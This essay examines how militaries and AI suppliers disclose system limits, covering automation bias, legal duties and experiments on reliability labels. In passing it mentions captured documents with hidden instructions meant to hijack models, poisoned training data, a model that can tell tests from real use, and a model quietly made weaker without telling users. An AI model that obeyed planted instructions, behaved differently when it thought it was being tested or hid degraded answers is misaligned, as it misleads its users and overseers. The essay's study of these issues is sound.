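The Political Declaration has the clearest wording on over-reliance. It says endorsing states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations. The training should be enough for them to make judgments that fit the context and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This applies to the commander who accepts a target list as well as the analyst who compiled it. Another provision calls for data sources and documentation that relevant defence personnel can examine and audit. But the declaration is not legally binding, and a state can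 endorse it without publishing any evidence that its training has changed.

Draft texts from the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have also included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at the talks agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Even a binding text might not cover software that only recommends targets, because the talks concern weapons.

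### The civilian comparison

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as some that police use to assess evidence, to provide written instructions. These must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also describe the training and test data.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design and deliver the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Military rules on disclosure tend to leave out authority. A police officer who knows the system's limits should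 also have the power to disregard it, while a Patriot operator may be under orders to let automatic mode run.

The Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company could therefore have to describe an image-analysis tool's limits in writing for a police force, but have no duty under the Act to do so for an army using a military version. An army can still demand the same information by contract. The civilian duties are also largely untried. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for many systems until as late as December 2027.

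### What a commander must know before an attack

The law of war is also relevant to disclosure, although it does not mention AI. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and they must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but its law-of-war manual requires feasible precautions.

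A commander who uses a detector to help verify a target needs to know how often it is wrong in those conditions to judge how much verification it provides. Suppose it labels a vehicle in a village as a launcher. If nine in ten such labels are right in that terrain, the label is strong evidence, though the commander would still need to consider who is nearby. If only three in ten are right, the vehicle is probably something else. If a drone could take a second look within ten minutes and the vehicle is not about to fire, the commander would struggle to argue that another check was not feasible.

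The treaty does not set a minimum accuracy, and what counts as "feasible" depends partly on the military situation. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders have to make decisions based on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This protects a commander whom nobody told about a fault. It is less clear whether it protects a headquarters that had months to ask for the test report and never did. The better reading is probably that a limit recorded in a test file is reasonably available to the people who plan a campaign, even if it isn't to an officer with one minute to decide. On that reading, armed forces have a legal reason to tell commanders about a system's limits before the fighting starts, although Article 57 does not require them to.

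The duty to verify covers input data as much as the model. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, the commanders who approved the strikes despite the warnings would have to show that another check was not feasible. Wanting to supply targets faster would be a weak defence unless delay would have caused a serious military disadvantage.

### Does disclosure shift the blame to the operator?

Telling an operator about a limit creates a record that the operator knew it. After an accident, the supplier, the testers and the commander can all point to the warning, and the operator, who had the least time to act on it, takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand over the F-18 is an example, because the Army had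 taught crews to trust the system.

The worry is most justified when a warning asks for something the operator cannot do. A warning such as "Users must verify all outputs" would protect whoever wrote it, but a team handling 5,000 targets a day could not follow it. War crimes generally require some form of intent or knowledge, so a warning could also increase an operator's legal exposure.

But keeping operators ignorant doesn't reliably protect them either. The reprimand in the F-18 case did not depend on a written warning, and better training might have prevented the shootdown. Records of disclosure can also be evidence against people higher up. If records show that a commander received a detector's snow results in January and ordered its use over snow in February, investigators have a reason to look beyond the operator. After the Tornado shootdown, the earlier test results were evidence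 against the Army as well as the crew.

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's own safety standard, which ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard. Designers should remove the hazard if they can. If they can't, the options in order of preference are changing the design to reduce it, adding safety features, and adding warning devices. Written warnings, procedures and training come last. Under that ranking, a supplier that could have put a climb-or-descent arrow on the Aegis display would not meet its duty by telling the crew to calculate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

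Armed forces can also report each of a system's limits to the person with the power to act on it. For example, the commander should receive a detector's results in snow and sign the order on how much checking to require. An operator who then follows the order has some protection. The directive requires "appropriate care" from those who authorise, direct and operate a weapon, but it does not divide responsibility among them or specify who is responsible for an accident when someone received a warning without enough time to act on it.

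Better records would help investigators. The Senate committee's text would require autonomous weapons to keep the data and logic behind each target selection, so investigators could check what the operator saw and how long it was on the screen. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could include cases where a crew remembered a warning and held fire.

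## What do suppliers disclose, and what do they withhold?

A military can tell its operators only what it knows about a system, and suppliers hold much of the information. AI laboratories publish long reports on their general-purpose models, but write them for every kind of customer. Companies that build military products can share test results privately with the governments that buy them. The Pentagon also receives briefings under contract, and outsiders have seen only censored versions of those contracts.

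### What a system card offers a military customer

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card reporting what it tested and which safeguards it added. System cards are much longer than model cards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published in September, describes the same arrangement. Users therefore need to know whether they have Fable or Mythos, as well as which version.

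In the June card, Anthropic describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets (some of them private) and material generated by other models. An analyst who studies shipping couldn't tell from this whether the model had learned from thousands of cargo manifests or none. In the July card for another model, Claude Opus 5, the section on training data is less than a page long. The contents list puts it on page 10, along with the sections on crowd workers and usage policy.

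The cards also cover hallucination, or invented content. In the summary of its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" on the previous Sonnet model. An improvement is hard to act on without a rate. A fall from 20% of answers to 10% and a fall from 2% to 1% both halve the rate, but an analyst would check every answer in the first case and perhaps only the important ones in the second.

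Even an exact rate would apply only to the tasks the laboratory tested. The Opus 5 card's summary lists software engineering, mathematics, long documents, professional work and healthcare, among others, but no military tasks. The results on long documents are probably of some use to an intelligence analyst. The Sonnet 5 card also cautions about tests in general, because Anthropic found signs that the model can largely distinguish a test from real use. This has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far, but a military tester should know about it.

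Captured documents may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack a model that reads them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 performed about as well as two earlier Anthropic models on tests of such attacks. This comparison is useful mainly to a customer who already knows how those models performed.

The June card also showed that users may not know when a publicly disclosed limit affects them. In the card, Anthropic disclosed that it had made Claude less effective at helping people develop rival AI models, without telling users when this happened. After a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Few military analysts ask for help building language models, but an analyst who gets a deliberately weakened answer needs a notice beside it, and is unlikely to learn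 of the limit from a 319-page document.

The military may not be using the model described in the public card. In a February statement, Anthropic's chief executive said the company had built custom models for national security customers (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Changes made for a military customer can alter how often a model refuses requests, makes things up or agrees with the user, so the customer would need a supplement to the card.

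Amodei's statement was also blunter about military reliability than most product documents, saying that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." An Anthropic official went further, telling Defense One (2026) that the company did not think it safe for the military to rely on its models in combat. Amodei's statement also said that the military was using Claude extensively for intelligence analysis and operational planning, but gave no indication of how often Claude was wrong at either task, which an operator would need to know.

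Suppliers can also present a limit as a benefit. The leading language models need a connection to the cloud, which troops may lose in the field. Defense One notes that OpenAI described its inability to put large models on the battlefield as a "safeguard". This limit may well prevent some misuse, but operators still need a plan for when the connection drops.

### Is disclosure about training data getting worse?

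The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and what happened after release.

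The fall partly reflects changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time. The four new companies alone could explain the fall only in an extreme case. If they had all scored zero and the other nine had averaged 58, the overall average would still have been about 40. But the stricter indicators make the real decline hard to measure.

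The total also covers subjects such as risk mitigation and economic impact, as Stanford HAI explains, so it does not show a trend for training data alone. A safer conclusion is that training data was among the least disclosed subjects in 2025. A military customer that wants more information will have to ask for it in a contract.

### What defence firms publish and what contracts provide

Palantir's public material mostly shows what its software can do. CSIS describes a 2023 demonstration in which an analyst asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions and receives possible courses of action. It also describes a 2026 blog post about bringing other companies' detections into Maven. CSIS relied on unpublished Palantir documentation for its list of Maven's basic functions. The CSIS explainer includes the company's claim that the number of users doubles every six months, but no error rate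 from the company.

Anduril builds drones that run on its proprietary AI and could strike targets with little or no human involvement, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Anduril and Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones, sell mainly to governments. They have less reason to publish a card than a lab with millions of public users, because their customers can demand test results privately. Private disclosure could serve operators well if the buyer asks for results broken down by condition and passes them on, but outsiders can't check whether the buyer does this.

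Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the public knows very little about AI companies' dealings with defence and intelligence agencies. More became public in September, when a lawsuit produced over 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents. They cover deals made in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

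*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to forecast risks, give seminars, take part in simulated crises and brief the Pentagon on how their models perform. The Pentagon can therefore learn more than the public does. But much of this exchange concerns strategy and future models, and it would help an analyst only if someone turned it into advice about the tool the analyst uses.

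A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract may help operators more directly, because it lets the company place engineers with combatant commands and other units. An analyst could ask such an engineer about a strange answer the same day, but the engineer would still work for the seller. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that laboratories' risk forecasts have offered little evidence and favoured speculative dangers that suit the companies. She wants independent assessments instead. Outsiders cannot judge the amendment's oversight provisions, because the government blacked out that whole section.

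### From Anthropic to a Maven user

Claude reached users of the Maven Smart System through several organisations. Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the secure platforms that hosted Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connected the model to Maven. CSIS reports that one Maven tool lets users analyse documents they upload, another provides assistants loaded with an organisation's information, and a third lets users build new functions without writing code.

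| Who | What they are likely to know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | What Claude learned from and how it did in the company's tests | What military users ask it to do |
| Palantir | Which documents and tools its software gives the model | What is in the training data |
| Whoever builds a function in Maven | The task and the instructions given to the model | How often the model fails at that task |
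| Analyst | The case at hand | Which model answered, and what anyone has tested |
| Commander | The finding and the planned action | Whether a model contributed to the finding |

Nobody in this chain automatically has an error rate for the finished product. Anthropic could measure how faithfully Claude summarises a document, and Palantir could measure how often its software finds the right one, but someone still has to test Claude and the software together on the unit's own task.

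Suppliers also learn little about how their systems are used. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike on the school in Minab. He replied, "We don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He also said that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here." The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who does not know how the model was used can't know whether the principle was followed. That seems right, since Amodei could have known what the rules required but not what happened that day.

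Anthropic had already told a court that it could neither see how the Pentagon used its models nor shut them down, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This claim helped the company's case, since the Pentagon accused it of interfering in sensitive operations, but it is consistent with Amodei's later answer. Anthropic also said in the filing that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, but Anthropic would not learn about later failures from those tests. If an analyst caught Claude inventing a source during the war, Anthropic could warn other users only if the military reported the mistake.

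Accounts differ even on what Claude did within Maven. Bloomberg reports that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest". The Next Web says Maven used them to generate and rank targets and to match weapons to those targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude was an add-on that helped other parts of the system work together and did not recommend targets directly. Depending on which account is right, users needed a warning about bad target suggestions or about garbled reports of other models' findings, and some may have needed both.

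The Pentagon has since replaced Claude. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In September Anthropic lost a legal challenge to the label (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). By then, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Maven had switched to other models "months ago".

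Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael also said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Neither comparison measures accuracy, and users may prefer a model either because it is more often right or because it disagrees with them less.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact, and that people who build AI applications now choose their own models (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). This makes disclosure harder, because a statement about Maven as a whole could be wrong for some of its applications, and a statement about one application would need a new test whenever its builder changed the model.

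### The Army's bill of materials

In 2023 the US Army proposed asking contractors for an "AI bill of materials". It borrowed the idea from software, where such a document lists a program's components so that a buyer can trace a faulty one. According to Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), the Army wanted a detailed list of what goes into building, training, validating and configuring a model, including an outline of the training data. Officials were mainly worried about sabotage, such as malicious code hidden in a model or training data that an enemy had distorted.

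Contractors feared that the Army's plan for an AI bill of materials would put their intellectual property at risk. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, had called the plan "critical" in August 2023, but the Army dropped it the following April, Breaking Defense reported. Bang promised to replace it with a "summary card", which he compared to a baseball card and described as less threatening to industry. The card would give a model's intended use and "certain stats about the algorithm", Demarest reports in *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler ‘baseball cards’*. At least one company, the security firm Trail of Bits, did not resist the plan and sent the Army recommendations.

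The summary card could be the better document for operators. A crew can use a statement of what a detector is for and how well it performs, but can do little with a list of software components. The Army's testers and security staff lost more, because without the fuller list they would find it harder to trace a poisoned dataset or check the supplier's figures. Operators also depend on those checks for a reliable card.

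### Reasons for secrecy

Suppliers and armed forces have several reasons to withhold information. Tiered access addresses many of them. Testers see the details in confidence, and operators learn what those details mean for their work.

Trade secrets are a weak reason to keep operators uninformed. A supplier's methods and choice of data may be very valuable to a competitor, but the supplier can tell operators that a system is untested in snow without revealing either. A poor result in snow might embarrass the supplier, and a rival could quote it in a bid. That would justify keeping the result within the armed forces, but not hiding it from the crew. The Army's experience shows that it is harder to agree on what testers may see. Testers could sign confidentiality agreements or inspect data on the supplier's premises, but a supplier with few competitors may still refuse access.

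Copyright gives laboratories another reason to say little about their data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes developers and copyright holders fighting over copyright in courts and legislatures. A full list of sources could show copyright holders whom to sue. Operators don't need that list, and testers could often work with just the facts that affect performance, such as the languages and dates the data covers.

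Classification is a better reason to withhold test results, which can reveal what a sensor can see or where a military expects to fight. Operators often have security clearances, but a clearance does not entitle them to every test report. Testers could write a version at a lower classification, telling operators when to seek a second source but omitting the sensor's range. Operators would then not know the reason for the instruction, which they may need in a case nobody foresaw. NATO members also use Maven, and CSIS describes the process of clearing American intelligence for foreign partners as notoriously slow. If a statement of the system's limits has to go through the same process, an allied analyst could receive a detection well before the warning that applies to it.

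Disclosing some limits would help an enemy more than disclosing others. An enemy can buy netting to cover its vehicles, but to exploit a weakness in snow it would have to wait for snow before moving its launchers. Maven has so many users that anything all of them can read may leak, and an enemy could infer a weakness even from an instruction to double-check vehicles under netting. Commanders might therefore tell every user about weaknesses in bad weather, but restrict warnings about a particular decoy to units likely to meet it. An enemy can also discover a weakness by watching which of its vehicles get hit, so withholding it from operators could leave them knowing less about their own system than the enemy does.

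Fear of liability can distort disclosure in two ways. A written record of a fault proves that the supplier knew about it, so the supplier may prefer not to look for faults. But a warning can also show that the customer knew, which encourages suppliers to list every conceivable failure in vague terms. Tiered access does little about either problem, because a confidential test report can still become evidence in court. Contracts that specified which conditions suppliers must test and report would help more, because a supplier would then break the contract if it skipped a required test or reported only general cautions.

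### What the White House accord asks of companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and two pages long.

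*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team should make sure these controls work, an outside auditor should assess them independently, and a board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

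The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

In Mascellino's account, the reports go to the board, and the accord does not require anyone to inform customers or operators. The risks it lists include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they were not meant to reach. An audit could cover all of these without measuring how often a model misreads a cargo manifest. Palantir and Anduril, which build models into military products, did not sign the accord.

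Operators could still benefit indirectly. The Pentagon buys from several of the signatories and could require them to share their auditors' findings with its testers. The testers would then have evidence from outside the seller's staff, but they would still have to try the model on military tasks and tell operators what they found.

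## Does telling people how reliable a system is change how they use it?

The simplest way to disclose a system's reliability is with one short statement, such as "right 80% of the time" or "still undergoing testing". In most experiments, such statements change how much people rely on the system. There is much less evidence that people then rely on it in the right cases. The clearest evidence comes from Canadian work on a simulated rifle-mounted aid, completed by 2009.

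### Telling friend from enemy with an imperfect aid

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three early studies in which university students viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. The students said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make errors, they came to distrust even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who received the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

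The explanation therefore reduced algorithm aversion but encouraged automation bias. Explaining an error can make it seem forgivable without showing how often it happens. Similarly, a briefing on why a detector confuses buses with launchers could leave operators too tolerant of a detector that does so constantly.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested the effect of telling people how reliable an aid is. Their experiments were part of a Canadian defence project on combat identification, the task of telling friend from enemy before firing. Bryant (2009) summarises the project in *Combat Identification (15au)*. Participants used a simulated version of an aid that sends a laser query from a rifle and waits for a reply from a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, so a soldier needs to know how reliably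 a missing reply indicates an enemy.

To measure over-reliance, the researchers had to work out how willing a participant ought to be to fire. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how readily they choose one of them (response bias). The best response bias depends on how common enemies are and how costly each mistake is. In simplified form, a soldier facing a silent target should fire only if:

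L > (F ÷ E) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

L is how many times more likely the target's appearance would be if it were an enemy than if it were a friend. F and E are the numbers of friends and enemies among the silent targets. Suppose a patrol meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, and its commander considers shooting a friend three times as bad as sparing an enemy:

| | Better aid | Poorer aid |
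|---|---|---|
| Friends who do not reply | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Enemies who do not reply | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Share of silent targets who are friends | 17% | 33% |
| Value that L must exceed | 0.6 | 1.5 |

With the better aid, the soldier should fire on a silent target even if it looks slightly more like a friend. With the poorer aid, the target should look more like an enemy before the soldier fires. A soldier who uses the better aid's threshold with the poorer aid relies too much on its silence and will shoot more friends.

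Participants misjudged the aid's reliability when they had to work it out themselves. When the researchers told them the true reliability, they trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately. This is good evidence for disclosure, because the figure they were given was correct and the researchers could compare their behaviour with a calculated optimum. But a unit in the field would have only a figure from past tests, perhaps in a different place, with no guarantee that it still held.

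A second experiment in the project varied how participants activated the aid and how it presented its answer. These changes affected participants' trust in the aid, but generally not their reliance on it. Studies that only ask people how much they trust a system can therefore be a poor guide to how they will use it.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then tested ways of displaying the reliability figure. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined its answer with its reliability than when the two appeared separately. They also became better at telling friend from enemy when the display was a graphic that dimmed and degraded as reliability fell. This suggests that a system such as Maven would do better to mark reliability on the yellow box itself than to list it in another window.

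Another combat-identification experiment used live ammunition. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their vision and fired rifles fitted with an aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both the dimming and the aid's reliability affected how they engaged targets. The experiment compared a good aid with a poor one, so it did not test whether knowing an aid's reliability changes how soldiers use it.

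### A testing label in nine countries

Larger experiments have given people a vaguer statement about how much testing an adviser has had. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran one with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. A journal published a revised version of the paper in 2024.

Participants used a few visible features to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They practised five times with feedback and then completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the conditions or as "still undergoing testing".

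The stronger label made people more likely to change their answer, by 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 2.5) and by 1.6 points when the adviser was human. These effects are small, since people changed their answer in 23% of advised rounds overall. Moving from the easier rounds to the harder ones had about twice as large an effect.

The label made little difference to people whose general trust in AI was below average, but considerably more to those whose trust was above average. Its effect also varied with skill. People who got all five practice rounds right changed their answer about 20% of the time when the AI had the stronger label and 16% when it had the weaker one. People who did badly in practice followed the AI at much the same rate under either label.

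A simple rule may explain why skill matters. Suppose an operator and an adviser disagree about a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. Let p be the chance that the operator's first answer is right, and r the adviser's reliability. The operator should keep the first answer if it is likelier that the operator is right and the adviser wrong than the reverse:

p(1 − r) > (1 − p)r

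This simplifies to p > r, so the operator should override the adviser only when their confidence in their own answer exceeds the adviser's reliability. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, an operator who is 95% sure should keep their own answer, and one who is 55% sure should switch to the adviser's. The reliability label hardly mattered to people who were guessing, because they had reason to follow any adviser they thought better than a coin toss. People who could do the task had to judge whether the adviser was better at it than they were.

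Neither label included a number they could use for that comparison. An adviser can undergo extensive testing and fail, and a system still in testing may already outperform the person using it. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to an encouraging or discouraging description, which is less informative than a measured error rate.

General knowledge of AI also affected how people used the advice. The researchers estimated that people with the least AI background changed their answer in 20% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half the changes made by those with little AI background turned a wrong answer into a right one, compared with nearly 70% for those with more background. The label did not produce this apparent improvement in calibration, which went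 with knowledge people already had.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier public sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had the stronger label and 4.6% when it had the weaker one. For matched members of the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. These figures combine AI and human advisers. The cadets treated the two much alike and responded more to an adviser's testing record than to whether it was a machine.

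The actual rates are probably about twice as high. The study's summary tables show that cadets changed their answer in 14% of all advised rounds and the public in 23%. In each group, that is roughly the sum of the rates for the two labels. Each rate therefore seems to be the number of changes under one label divided by the number of rounds under both. If so, cadets changed their answer in about 17% of rounds with the stronger label and 9% with the weaker one. Either way, they were nearly twice as likely to change it when the adviser had the stronger label.

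The public's apparent indifference to the label is less certain. With 702 people, and using the doubled rates, the label's effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.5 to +2.7 percentage points, a range that includes the 1.7 points Horowitz and Kahn found with an AI adviser in the full sample. Young graduates and students may well respond to the label as weakly as everyone else.

Kahn and colleagues link the cadets' response to West Point's efforts to teach justified confidence, which means matching expectations of a system to its accuracy. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can do a task have more reason to care whether their adviser has been tested, so the cadets' sensitivity to the label may come as much from their skill at recognising aircraft as from anything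 they learned about AI.

### Why the study gives two sets of error rates

Kahn and colleagues also counted how often people followed wrong AI advice, using only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice. Cadets changed a right answer to match wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The study's regression model, which adjusts for differences such as age, sex and AI background, gives higher rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

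The two sets of rates have different denominators. The lower ones appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The regression counts only rounds with wrong advice. Since the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation would be right, about half the rounds had wrong advice, and halving the denominator roughly doubles the rate:

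| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times people followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice, if that was half | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression estimate, with 95% interval | 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) |

The higher figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know what will happen when a system is wrong, but even they may understate the risk. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, because the others already agree with it. If first answers were right as often as during practice, wrong advice contradicted cadets about 200 times and the public about 410 times. Cadets would then have switched to the wrong answer in roughly 10% of those cases and the public in 35%. On this estimate, the cadets' advantage is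 larger than the published rates suggest.

The same problem affects the figures for algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that the two groups were equally averse. But the advice was correct in only about half the trials, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected about nine-tenths of the correct advice. More likely, the count includes many trials in which people kept their first answer because it matched the AI's advice.

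Practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many of the cadets' 229 apparent rejections were really agreement. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, about 200 were, and the cadets rejected correct advice in about half of the cases where it contradicted them, compared with about four-fifths for the public. However, practice had no time limit. If the cadets' accuracy fell to 60% under time pressure, their rejection rate would be about 72%, much closer to the public's. The published counts don't show whether cadets were less averse than the public, but they only weakly support the claim that the two groups were the same.

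### What the labels could not show

The labels were unrelated to whether the advice was right. An adviser described as extensively tested was right about half the time, and so was one described as still in testing. Cadets who followed the stronger label therefore couldn't benefit from it, because they would have accepted more wrong advice along with more right advice. Their response was sensible, since they had no reason to think the label was empty. But it is evidence only that they noticed the label, not that their reliance was calibrated.

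Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer for an adviser with an impressive testing record, although its advice was no more accurate than a coin toss. The US Army's Patriot crews had also heard that their system was reliable. If a supplier's description overstates a system's testing, operators who heed it may be more at risk of false reassurance than those who ignore it.

Every recommendation came with one of the two labels, and participants received no advice at all in the control rounds, so the study cannot show how people treat an AI when they have been told nothing about its testing. The weaker label may have made cadets more cautious, which would reduce over-reliance, or the stronger one may have made them more trusting, which would not. The published error rates also combine both labels, so they don't show whether cadets followed wrong advice less often when they knew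 the AI was still in testing.

Another problem is that the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater AI background comes from exposure since 2022. Three more years of seeing chatbots make things up could have made the public more sceptical too. The gap weakens the comparison between cadets and the public, but not the evidence for the label's effect among cadets, who all took the survey in the same month.

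Neither comparison shows that West Point's training caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign anyone to receive it. They say they cannot prove its effect. Of the 529 cadets they contacted, 45% took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. These volunteers may have been keener or more careful than their classmates. They were also students at a screen, and an experienced operator on a night shift might pay less attention to a familiar label.

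### Commanders and the accuracy of a weapon

Commanders also use reliability statements to decide how much freedom to give a system. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested this in a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They mainly wanted to compare people's choices with those of language models, but they also varied what they told the teams about an AI-enabled weapon.

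The players acted as senior officials advising the president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats were crowding a US carrier group, whose ships had a new AI defence system. Teams could recommend letting the system choose targets and fire, letting it choose targets while a person controlled the firing, or leaving both to people. They could also recommend holding fire.

Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70–85% of tests, and others read 95–99%. The researchers also varied whether the crew was well trained or had only basic training. Teams with the well-trained crew also read that the system had undergone safety evaluation in stressful conditions much like those of the crisis.

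Neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. This is surprising because, if the system assessed 200 boats, it would get 30 to 60 wrong at the lower accuracy and only 2 to 10 wrong at the higher one. The teams' choices later in the game did depend on whether China seemed to want escalation, so they were not simply ignoring their briefings.

The wargame may have been too small to detect an effect. If 24 teams read each accuracy figure and half of one group chose an option, the other group's share would have had to be about 28 percentage points higher or lower for the difference to be statistically significant. A 15-point difference would matter a great deal to a navy, but this wargame would probably not have detected it.

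The rest of the briefing may also have outweighed the accuracy figure. Every team read that the system had met all its testing requirements, although nobody had used it in a crisis. They also read that it was 25–30% more effective in combat when it operated by itself, and that existing defences could not respond quickly enough. The president's first priority was to protect American lives. A team could reasonably have decided that using even the less accurate system was better than responding too slowly.

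The figure was also hard to use because it combined missed attackers with false alarms and came without a comparable figure for human crews. More teams might have kept a person in control of firing if they had been told in the briefing that the system would mistake 20 in 100 harmless boats for attackers, while a trained crew would mistake 5.

Two newer military studies concern trust. Lushenko (2025) ran a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which people judge hypothetical options whose features the researcher varies at random. Kahn and colleagues cite it, along with earlier work on cadets, as evidence that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, studied fighter pilots' control of collaborative combat aircraft, drones that fly alongside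 crewed jets. Such studies can help designers, but measuring a pilot's trust in a recommendation does not show whether the pilot would catch a wrong one. In the Canadian experiments, trust changed with the aid's design, but reliance mostly did not.

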